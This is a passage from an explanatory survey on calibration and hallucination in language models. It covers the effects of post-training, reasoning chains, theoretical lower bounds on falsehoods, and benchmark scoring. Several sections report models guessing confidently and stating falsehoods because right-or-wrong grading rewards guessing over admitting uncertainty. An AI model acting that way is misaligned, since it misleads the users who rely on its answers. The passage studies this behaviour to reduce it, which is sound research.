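Text also contains false beliefs. Wagner and Abend use figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which roughly 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced these shares would tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that most people disagree. Wagner and Abend would prefer a reply that describes the split in opinion. But a model with access to the scientific evidence should not assign a 10% probability to the Earth being flat just because 10% of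 people believe it.

The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the chance that the answer is right. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority answer will be right about 98% of the time, although typically only about 60% of the group gives it.

### Dice and cards

Games of chance are a convenient test because the true probabilities are known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and asked for only the result. They collected five replies to each prompt and recorded the probability of each reply's tokens. They then repeated the test with "fair", "randomly" or "uniformly at random" added to each prompt. The table gives the average probability of the replies in the second version.

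| Prompt | True chance of each outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a fair six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card uniformly at random | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |

All the replies were possible outcomes, but both models said "heads" and "4" every time. Asking for a uniformly random card lowered the average probability of GPT-4.1's choice from 0.4 to 0.13. The same request raised DeepSeek's from 0.6 to 0.994, and DeepSeek picked the seven of hearts each time.

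In follow-up chats, GPT-4.1 "rolled" a four and then correctly gave the chance of a four as one in six. DeepSeek described its coin flip as 50/50. These chats were informal, but they show that it would be misleading to read the token probability as a belief about the die, since a model can write "4" with probability 0.92 and still give the right odds when asked.

This habit might survive training because, by the coin formula, someone guessing a fair coin is right half the time however often they say heads, so training for accuracy doesn't correct a preference for heads. That preference is harmless if the user wants a guess, but not if they want a simulated toss. Wagner and Abend suggest that for requests like "choose a random number" the model could state the distribution instead. A separate program could then draw from it.

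Five replies per prompt is a small sample, though the coin result is too extreme for that to matter much. DeepSeek's figures for the die are puzzling because the model answered "4" in all ten replies, yet the average reported probability of that answer was about 0.3 for the plain prompt and 0.59 for the fair die. If those were the real probabilities, ten fours in a row would happen less than once in a thousand tests. The reported values may not describe how the service chose its tokens.

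Lovering and colleagues had earlier stated the odds in the prompt, for example by describing a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles. Toney-Wails and Wails report that the models in that study also failed to match the stated proportions and were sensitive to the prompt's wording. The two models that Toney-Wails and Wails tested themselves are both assistants, so their results cannot show whether post-training caused the mismatch, which would require comparing models before and after post-training.

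### What post-training changes

Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022. They mostly studied base models, but they also tested an assistant they trained with rewards for being helpful and harmless. Its probabilities were badly miscalibrated. A temperature of 2.5, which flattens the distribution, largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. The researchers warned that heavier reward training might cause distortions that no temperature could repair.

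OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed the same change. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence both that the base model was well calibrated and that reward training made its calibration worse.

Rewards could produce overconfidence that adjusting a single temperature can nearly undo, as a simple calculation shows. Rewards depend on individual answers, not on the model's distribution over answers, so a model would get the most reward on average by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the usual penalty, the best trade-off is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

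Suppose a calibrated base model answers yes-or-no questions, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and β is 1/3. On a question where "yes" has a 0.7 chance of being right, the multipliers are e^2.1 for "yes" and e^0.9 for "no". After normalization, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.7 to 0.89.

| Chance that the top answer is right | Its probability after reward training | The same at temperature 2.5 |
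|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The value of β here corresponds to a temperature of 2.5, and real reward training is much messier. But the example shows that rewards can inflate every probability without changing the order of the answers. A smaller β would push all three probabilities closer to 1.

Different post-training procedures can affect calibration differently. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version trained further on example answers and a third version that had this training followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

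This fits their theory of semantic calibration, which applies to training on example answers because that training uses the same log loss as pretraining. DPO uses a different loss, which a model can reduce by becoming overconfident. All three models share the same pretraining, so it cannot explain the differences between them. But the result comes from one series of models with one recipe for each stage, and other recipes might harm calibration less.

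In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 base and instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, from the agreement among ten samples, and from the certainty the models stated in numbers or words.

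Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of the letter probabilities and of the agreement among samples, but it made both better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved the calibration of the confidence that models stated in their answers. Terranova and colleagues attribute this improvement to base models' difficulty with following instructions and producing a set format, which stating a confidence requires.

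Across the models as a whole, though, the letter probabilities were the best calibrated and the stated percentages the worst. The order changed when the researchers removed the answer options and let a smaller set of instruction-tuned models reply freely. The average token probability then had an ECE of 0.537, compared with 0.490 for confidence expressed in words. Both are very poor, and the change shows how much the advantage of token probabilities depends on having a single letter to measure.

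Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) examined models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. The evidence of harm is strongest for training with rewards or preferences, and for the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs rather than the confidence it states.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

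Models that write out a derivation before answering complicate matters, because the final answer then has two different probabilities. If r is a derivation and a is an answer:

p(a | question) = sum over r of p(r | question) × p(a | question, r)

The left side is the chance that the model reaches this answer through any derivation, which we can estimate by sampling repeatedly. The last factor is the chance that it writes the answer after one particular derivation, which the final answer's token probabilities measure. If 60% of a model's derivations lead to 42 and 40% lead to other numbers, the left side is 0.6 for 42. But after a derivation that ends in "so the total is 42", the model will repeat 42 almost every time, so the last factor is close to 1.

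Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K's maths problems, because different derivations of the same problem often ended in different answers, even though the most common answer was nearly always right. If about 60% of the derivations on a typical problem reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the semantic confidence is about 0.6, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%.

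The 0.6 is the correct chance that a single derivation is right, but a poor estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right. A user who asks once can therefore be 60% confident in the answer, while a user who samples 50 answers and keeps the most common one should be much more confident. The same distinction applies to the 101 people who answered a yes-or-no question.

Taking the most common answer helps only if the mistakes differ. When many derivations share a mistake, the most common answer can be wrong and still make up a large share of the answers. This may partly explain why assistants that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, though Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this explanation.

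The other probability, measured after a single derivation, tends to err in the opposite direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three sets of maths problems, comparing the length-normalized probability of the final answer's tokens with that of the whole response. The table shows results for two of the models on GSM8K and a harder set, GSMHard.

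| Model and problems | Accuracy | ECE, final answer only | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.165 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.615 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.256 |

For Qwen3-4B, the calibration error of the final answer almost equals the share of problems that the model got wrong, because the model gave the final tokens a probability close to 1 whether the derivation was right or wrong. That probability therefore gave very little information about whether the answer was correct.

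The whole response contains more information. Ma and colleagues tracked the average token probability through Llama-3.1-8B's responses and found that it tended to rise in those that ended in a right answer and fall in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap came from many small differences that added up over the derivation, not from any single token.

But the average still did not follow how hard the problems were. With a plain average over all tokens, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where it was right 82% of the time. On GSMHard, its accuracy fell to 35% and its ECE rose to 0.457. Judging from these figures, its average confidence was roughly 0.8 on both sets. The low ECE on GSM8K was therefore partly luck, because the average token probability happened to be close to the model's accuracy there.

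### Calibration failure or category error?

Wagner and Abend argue from their framework that calling the overconfidence of assistants a calibration failure is a "category error". They reason that an assistant is supposed to give the best answer it can, so its probability should concentrate on its best guess and exceed the chance that the guess is right. They see the many reports of overconfidence as evidence for this view. They object on the same grounds to tests that compare a model's hedging with the probabilities of its answers.

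Much of this is convincing for models trained with rewards. A reward for right answers does not encourage a model to keep 30% of its probability on an answer that is right 30% of the time. The coin example and the difference between the DPO model and its predecessors both support this.

The argument is weaker for base models. Wagner and Abend treat a question with worked examples in the prompt as a request for the best response, so an ideal model would put nearly all its probability on one answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used such prompts, but the base models they tested spread probability across answers roughly in line with their accuracy. Wagner and Abend also cite Kadavath and colleagues as finding that language models are poorly calibrated, but that study's main result was that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

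A real model may divide its probability between answers where an ideal model would not. Suppose text that asks for the capital of Australia almost always goes on to name Canberra. An ideal model of that text would give Canberra nearly all the probability. A weaker model may have learned only that the answer is either Canberra or Sydney. Its log loss is then lowest if it divides the probability according to how often each kind of answer is right on questions it cannot tell apart. The probability is divided because the model doesn't know the answer, not because people write different answers. An answer's probability can therefore match its chance of being right, and comparing the two is not a category error for a model trained this way.

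Accuracy does not require overconfidence either. The coin guesser had to choose between accuracy and calibration only because its answers were sampled randomly. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and software always outputs the most probable answer, the answer is right 70% of the time, which matches the model's confidence. Wagner and Abend describe this combination when they define a predictor as a decision rule applied to a distribution. The most probable answer class is harder to find when answers are longer, but repeated sampling can find it. The overconfidence of assistants is thus a result of how developers train them.

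The dispute is therefore partly about words. Wagner and Abend are right that reward training was never meant to produce calibrated probabilities, so it may be unfair to call the result a "failure". But someone who reads 0.97 as a 97% chance of being right will still be wrong by the same amount, and measuring calibration shows how large that error is.

Wagner and Abend want to use probabilities that models report explicitly instead of token probabilities. They concede that these reports are often poorly calibrated today, but argue that this reflects limits in the model's knowledge and reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Removing a bias such as a preference for heads from the token probabilities would require different data or a different loss. Their approach is a reasonable bet for future models, but on the multiple-choice questions that Terranova and colleagues used, it would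 currently replace the best-calibrated measure with a worse one.

### Why miscalibrated probabilities can still be useful

The best reason to keep using an assistant's token probabilities is that they can rank answers well even when their values are wrong. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) provide evidence for this in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They tested 14 assistants on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two prompt wordings, and recorded the probability of the option letter each model chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated.

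Discrimination did improve with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Falcon 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. Llama 3 70B answered 78% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.82, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.86. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the questions all had listed options, so the figures may not apply to current models or to open questions. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improves discrimination, which suggests that the general pattern still holds.

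A ranking is enough to decide when a model should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected score for answering is q − c × (1 − q), which is positive when q is greater than c / (1 + c). The threshold is 1/2 when c is 1 and 2/3 when c is 2.

One can apply these thresholds directly if the probabilities are calibrated, but otherwise has to choose a cut-off from examples. Plaut and colleagues chose theirs using just 20 questions with known answers, and declining to answer when the probability fell below it substantially improved the scores for both values of c.

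Probabilities rank answers poorly when too many answers get the same one. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o Mini gave its answer a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. No cut-off can separate right from wrong answers that have the same confidence. Recalibration can still improve the average level of confidence by using labelled examples to estimate how often the model is right at each raw value. After recalibration, the average ECE across the models was below 5% on most benchmarks, but 7.4% on a set of medical questions.

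Recalibration may not need many examples. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled problems were enough for large improvements, even for the overconfident final-answer tokens. But a correction that works for one model and one set of problems can worsen calibration on another model or other problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted on GSM8K lowered ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. A correction fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

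## Why a well-calibrated text generator still states falsehoods

Even a perfectly calibrated model can write falsehoods most of the time. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appears in the model's training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The distribution is calibrated because each date has a probability of 1/365 and is right 1 time in 365, but any date the model writes will be wrong 99.7% of the time.

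As with the coin, a single reply doesn't show the uncertainty. A reply such as "She was born on 3 July" looks just like one about a famous person's birthday, even though fifty samples would contain about 47 different dates.

Researchers call plausible falsehoods generated by language models hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

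### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on how often a calibrated model states falsehoods. The paper considers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. In its simplified setting, each training document contains at most one such fact, all the facts in the training text are true, and the model writes without a prompt.

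The limit depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. If the text mentions facts 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are of facts that appear only once, the classical Good-Turing estimate is that about 20% of further mentions from the same source would be of new facts. The reasoning is that if one of the 1,000 mentions is removed at random, the other 999 lack that fact only if it appeared once, which happens 20% of the time.

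A model that imitates the source closely will therefore produce unseen "facts" about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

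Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies of facts in the source. If a model is calibrated, the facts it assigns probability z have an average frequency of z in the source. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts because calibrated token probabilities guarantee very little. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two can have calibrated token probabilities and still write mostly gibberish.

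The bound doesn't explain why models hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that the training text repeats. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, so the bound also doesn't explain why models so often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

The bound is also weak for birthdays. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, which would cancel almost any share of facts seen once. That term is negligible for facts like the lunch, where there are far more possible falsehoods.

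### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai and Vempala, with Nachum and Zhang, later found a more general bound that covers prompts, replies of "I don't know" and other kinds of error. They published a revised version of this work in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The main idea is that a model that writes only valid statements could also be used to recognize them, so if recognizing them is hard, writing them must be hard too.

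They call the recognition task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test examples are valid strings drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from all the plausible errors. The classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting a string if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is:

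err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that it misclassifies.
- |V| is the number of valid strings.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of strings the model would accept, p̂(T) is the probability that the model writes one of them, and p(T) is the probability that the source contains one.

The proof treats accepted and rejected strings separately. Each accepted error adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because errors make up half the test and are drawn uniformly. The model generates that same error with probability above 1/|E|, so accepted strings contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

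The classifier's mistakes among rejected strings are the valid ones. They contribute half their source probability to err_iiv, so doubling that contribution gives p(rejected), the total probability of rejected strings in the source. The model's total probability for rejected strings differs from this by δ. At most |V| of these strings are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total. The rest, at least p(rejected) − δ − |V|/|E|, must belong to errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

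A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". The table shows the result for four models, assuming the source always gives the true date.

| What the model writes | err | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally often | 0.997 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 |
| The same wrong date every time | 1 | 0.501 | 1 | None |
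| "I don't know" every time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | None |
| The true date every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the first row, the bound nearly equals the true error rate. The second and third rows both have a δ of 1, even though one model is always wrong and the other never is. A model that lacks the fact needs a large δ to avoid errors, but a large δ does not by itself prevent them.

Applied to many arbitrary facts at once, the result again depends on the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If N is the number of training examples and each question has 364 wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%:

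err ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday examples concern people whose birthdays appear once, and δ is zero, the floor is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. The 20% is illustrative, because nobody has measured this share in a real training set. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

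A calibrated model need not do much worse than this floor. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does, and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the possible answers.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not stop a calibrated model from stating falsehoods. The model copies how often writers express ignorance, but writers often know things the model does not. An obituary writer normally knows the date of birth, so obituaries give a model few examples of doubt about birthdays.

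A model can make errors even when it isn't missing any facts. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model gives the same probabilities for each and is wrong at least half the time on average. Kalai and colleagues prove this using a version of the bound for questions with exactly one valid answer. This version has no δ term.

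### What δ measures

The quantity δ measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between how often the source and the model produce strings to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. If 70% of source strings are above the threshold but 80% of the model's strings are, δ is 0.1. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate δ from samples of source and model strings, without checking whether the statements in them are true.

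Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking a weather forecaster. A very lenient test compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. A stricter test makes the same comparison only for days when the forecast was above some threshold, which is roughly what δ measures. The usual definition of calibration is stricter still, because it requires forecasts to match the frequency of rain at every forecast level.

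Pretraining tends to keep δ small for much the same reason that it can calibrate a base model's answer classes. Suppose we multiply the probability of every string in T by a factor s and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Apart from a constant, the training loss becomes:

−p(T) × log s + log(s × p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is nonzero, a simple rescaling could therefore lower the model's loss, but pretraining is assumed to leave no such improvements available.

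A model can have a small δ without having calibrated confidence in its claims. δ compares the model with the source text, which matches the truth only because the theory assumes error-free data. δ also concerns the total probability of a large set of strings, so it is zero even for a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible string the same probability.

A model can have either kind of calibration without the other. If the model that spreads its probability evenly over all dates is asked how likely it is that the person was born on 3 July, it could correctly answer 1 in 365 or wrongly answer 95%. Neither answer would change the δ calculated for the birthday question. The model that always answers the birthday question with "I don't know" has a δ of 1 on that question, but it could still give the correct probability for 3 July if asked.

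*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* states that models "should be poorly calibrated" after alignment. Calibration here means how well a model's outputs match the text it learned from. An assistant that declines to guess birthdays matches that text less closely, but it can still give accurate probabilities for the claims it makes.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

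Most people use post-trained models rather than base models, and post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Of the ten they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than no answer.

Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. If it guesses on those 40, it gets about 68 right and 32 wrong, compared with 60 right and none wrong if it declines to answer them. Guessing therefore scores higher on accuracy, even though it adds 32 falsehoods and only eight right answers. If the scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, guessing would score about 36 and declining would score 60.

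On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of the newer GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. When the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, as in the earlier example of a model that can decline to answer, and also stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance q of being right is greater than t. The table gives the expected score of answering at different thresholds, including for the birthday guess.

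| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | q = 0.95 | q = 0.80 | q = 0.60 | q = 1/365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −3.00 | −8.97 |

An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving at a confidence threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.9. If the penalty for a wrong answer isn't stated, a model has to guess how cautious to be, because no single policy is best for every penalty. Some human exams already state such penalties in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. Researchers can test for this by comparing right, wrong and missing answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability or adding up the probabilities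 of different wordings of its answer.

The *Nature* version reports tests of four leading models from late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This would catch nearly all the birthday guesses, since two dates picked uniformly at random from 365 rarely match. The table shows how the check affected ordinary accuracy and scores when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to a penalty of one point.

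| Model | Accuracy, no scoring stated | Same, with check | Score with stated threshold | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score calculated with the stated threshold. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a method that reduces falsehoods. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but without the check, all four still had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

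These results support the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution. They don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks, because measuring that would require training models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Stated confidence thresholds are somewhat artificial, since few users say how sure they want a model to be. Giving a model a search engine reduces the number of questions it can't answer, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

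### Objections to the theory

Real training data is much messier than the theory assumes. It contains errors, repeats some facts thousands of times and describes a changing world. Kalai and Vempala reply that their result is a lower limit on hallucination, and that a model that hallucinates with perfect data should hallucinate at least as much with worse data. This is a good answer to the objection about errors.

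The theory has a weaker answer to the objection that few facts are entirely arbitrary. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict a meal that the text never mentions. Such clues make it easier to tell true statements from false ones, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements. The theory is therefore more convincing for arbitrary facts such as birthdays than for partly predictable ones.

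Wagner and Abend object to the assumption that text generation should be calibrated at all. Of their three targets for an answer's probability, δ concerns the frequency of text, which is the wrong one for an assistant.

This objection is fair for assistants, but it doesn't refute the bound. Kalai and his co-authors treat calibration as a likely result of pretraining, not as a goal for the finished product, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program could avoid them by answering from a fixed database, using a calculator for sums and otherwise saying "I don't know".

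A model that puts all its probability on the best answer can still state falsehoods. If it doesn't know a person's birthday and always gives the same date, it is wrong 99.7% of the time on average. To avoid misleading the user, it has to decline to answer or express its doubt. Wagner and Abend's preferred solution is to report the probabilities explicitly, which would express that doubt. Kalai and colleagues note that this can sound unnatural, as in a reply that someone is "1/365 certain" of a date.

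Das and Srivastava's response, *Innovation* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about giving up calibration. They replace calibration with a simpler quantity called innovation, the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that true statements are rare. They prove that a model that hallucinates must innovate, and that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability.

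Suppose one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, and a model gives unseen statements a total probability of 5%. However the model divides that 5% among them, on average 99.9% of it goes to false statements, so the expected rate of falsehoods is 4.995%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the model is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model still gives some probability to unseen statements.

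Das and Srivastava point out that this framework has no notion of truth apart from the source, so any statement that the source could never produce counts as a hallucination. This rule is reasonable for birthdays but not for a correct sum that nobody has written down before. A model can work out the sum from rules it has learned, so avoiding every unseen statement would keep it from giving many true answers as well as false ones.

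## Asking the model how likely an answer is to be right

A model that guesses a birthday at random could still give the date a 1 in 365 chance of being right if asked. Researchers ask for this probability in several ways, and the table shows a sample prompt for each.

| Method | Sample prompt | Source of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Perth. Answer:" | The probability of the token "B" |
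| P(True) | "What is the capital of Australia? Proposed answer: Canberra. Is this (A) true or (B) false?" | The probability of the token "A" |
| P(IK), for "I know" | "What is the capital of Australia?" | A number from an extra output added to the network |
| Stated number | "What is the capital of Australia? Give one guess and your probability, from 0 to 1, that it is right." | The number in the reply |
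| Stated phrase | "What is the capital of Australia? Give one guess and say whether it is almost certain, likely, unlikely or almost surely wrong." | The phrase, which the researcher converts to a number |

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase requires only its text output, so this works with any assistant. The other methods normally need access to the network or its probabilities.

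Kadavath and colleagues did the founding work on the first three methods in 2022. They trained four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice questions, trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths problems and programming.

### Why lettered options work

Models remained well calibrated with lettered options across BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on harder sets such as logic questions. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, where Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a base model's open answers to be calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and with five worked examples in the prompt. But Kadavath and colleagues found that, across the BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy on a task did not predict calibration on it.

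The prompt has to list the options so that the letter B can stand for every wording of a claim. Otherwise the model would divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer replies.

Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's original format, even though the model still sees the options. That format lists them without letters, and the model has to write out its choice in full.

Showing the model answer options also changes the question. Suppose a model, asked without options who wrote an obscure book, would name Smith 30% of the time, Jones 10% of the time and dozens of other people the rest of the time. If the prompt offers only Smith and Jones, the model should give Smith 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Both figures can be calibrated, but the 75% is the chance that Smith wrote the book if one of the two did.

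Performance dropped with "none of the above" partly because the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, even when given 20 worked examples.

### P(True), where the two kinds of confidence meet

P(True) doesn't need a list of rival answers. It is a single next-token probability:

P(True) = p("A" | question, proposed answer, "Is this (A) true or (B) false?")

The network computes the probability of the token "A" as it does any other token probability. But "A" here means that the proposed answer is true, so its probability is also the network's confidence in that claim.

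The proposed answer is part of the prompt, so its length and wording don't directly reduce P(True). "It's Paris" had a sequence probability of only 0.16 in the earlier example, but its P(True) could be 0.95. The method also suits questions with many right answers. A model asked to name a prime can spread its probability over dozens of primes and still give each one a P(True) close to 1.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the format on answers from existing multiple-choice questions. For each question, they asked separately about the right answer and one random wrong answer. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

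Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The examples came from the same test as the questions, so they may have shown the model how often its answers on that test were right. Someone without labelled questions of the same kind can't assume they would get the same result.

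Models have difficulty judging their own answers partly because their mistakes tend to be answers they rate as likely to be right. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers.

The base models in these experiments had no explicit sign of who had written a proposed answer, whereas a conversation with an assistant marks who wrote each message. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This difference is a bias because the claim is the same in both cases.

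Self-evaluation improved when the prompt also contained five answers the model had sampled for the question. If those samples name four different presidents, the disagreement is evidence that any one of them may be wrong. P(True) can then reflect agreement among samples, which is what semantic confidence measures. The gain was smaller for programs and worked maths solutions, perhaps because it is harder to tell whether two long answers agree.

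In these experiments, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall. The advantage grew with model size, which suggests that the models' ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them.

Post-training could distort P(True) as it distorts other token probabilities, because rewarding correct verdicts should push it towards 0 or 1. Wagner and Abend's argument for explicit probabilities implies that a stated "70%" avoids this problem in principle.

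### P(IK), an estimate made before answering

P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output to the network and trained it together with the rest of the model. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and marked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The average loss for an estimate p is then:

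−(2/3) × log p − (1/3) × log(1 − p)

If 20 of the 30 answers sampled for a question are right, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts p = 2/3. The training therefore teaches the model to predict the share of its samples that will be right. This prediction is called P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. Unlike semantic confidence, it should be 0 when all 30 samples give the same wrong answer.

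Despite the label "I know", P(IK) can be high when a model is only guessing. If the task is to name a composite number up to 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four, so a calibrated P(IK) would be about 0.75.

The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter model did after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither version trained on GSM8K.

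| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
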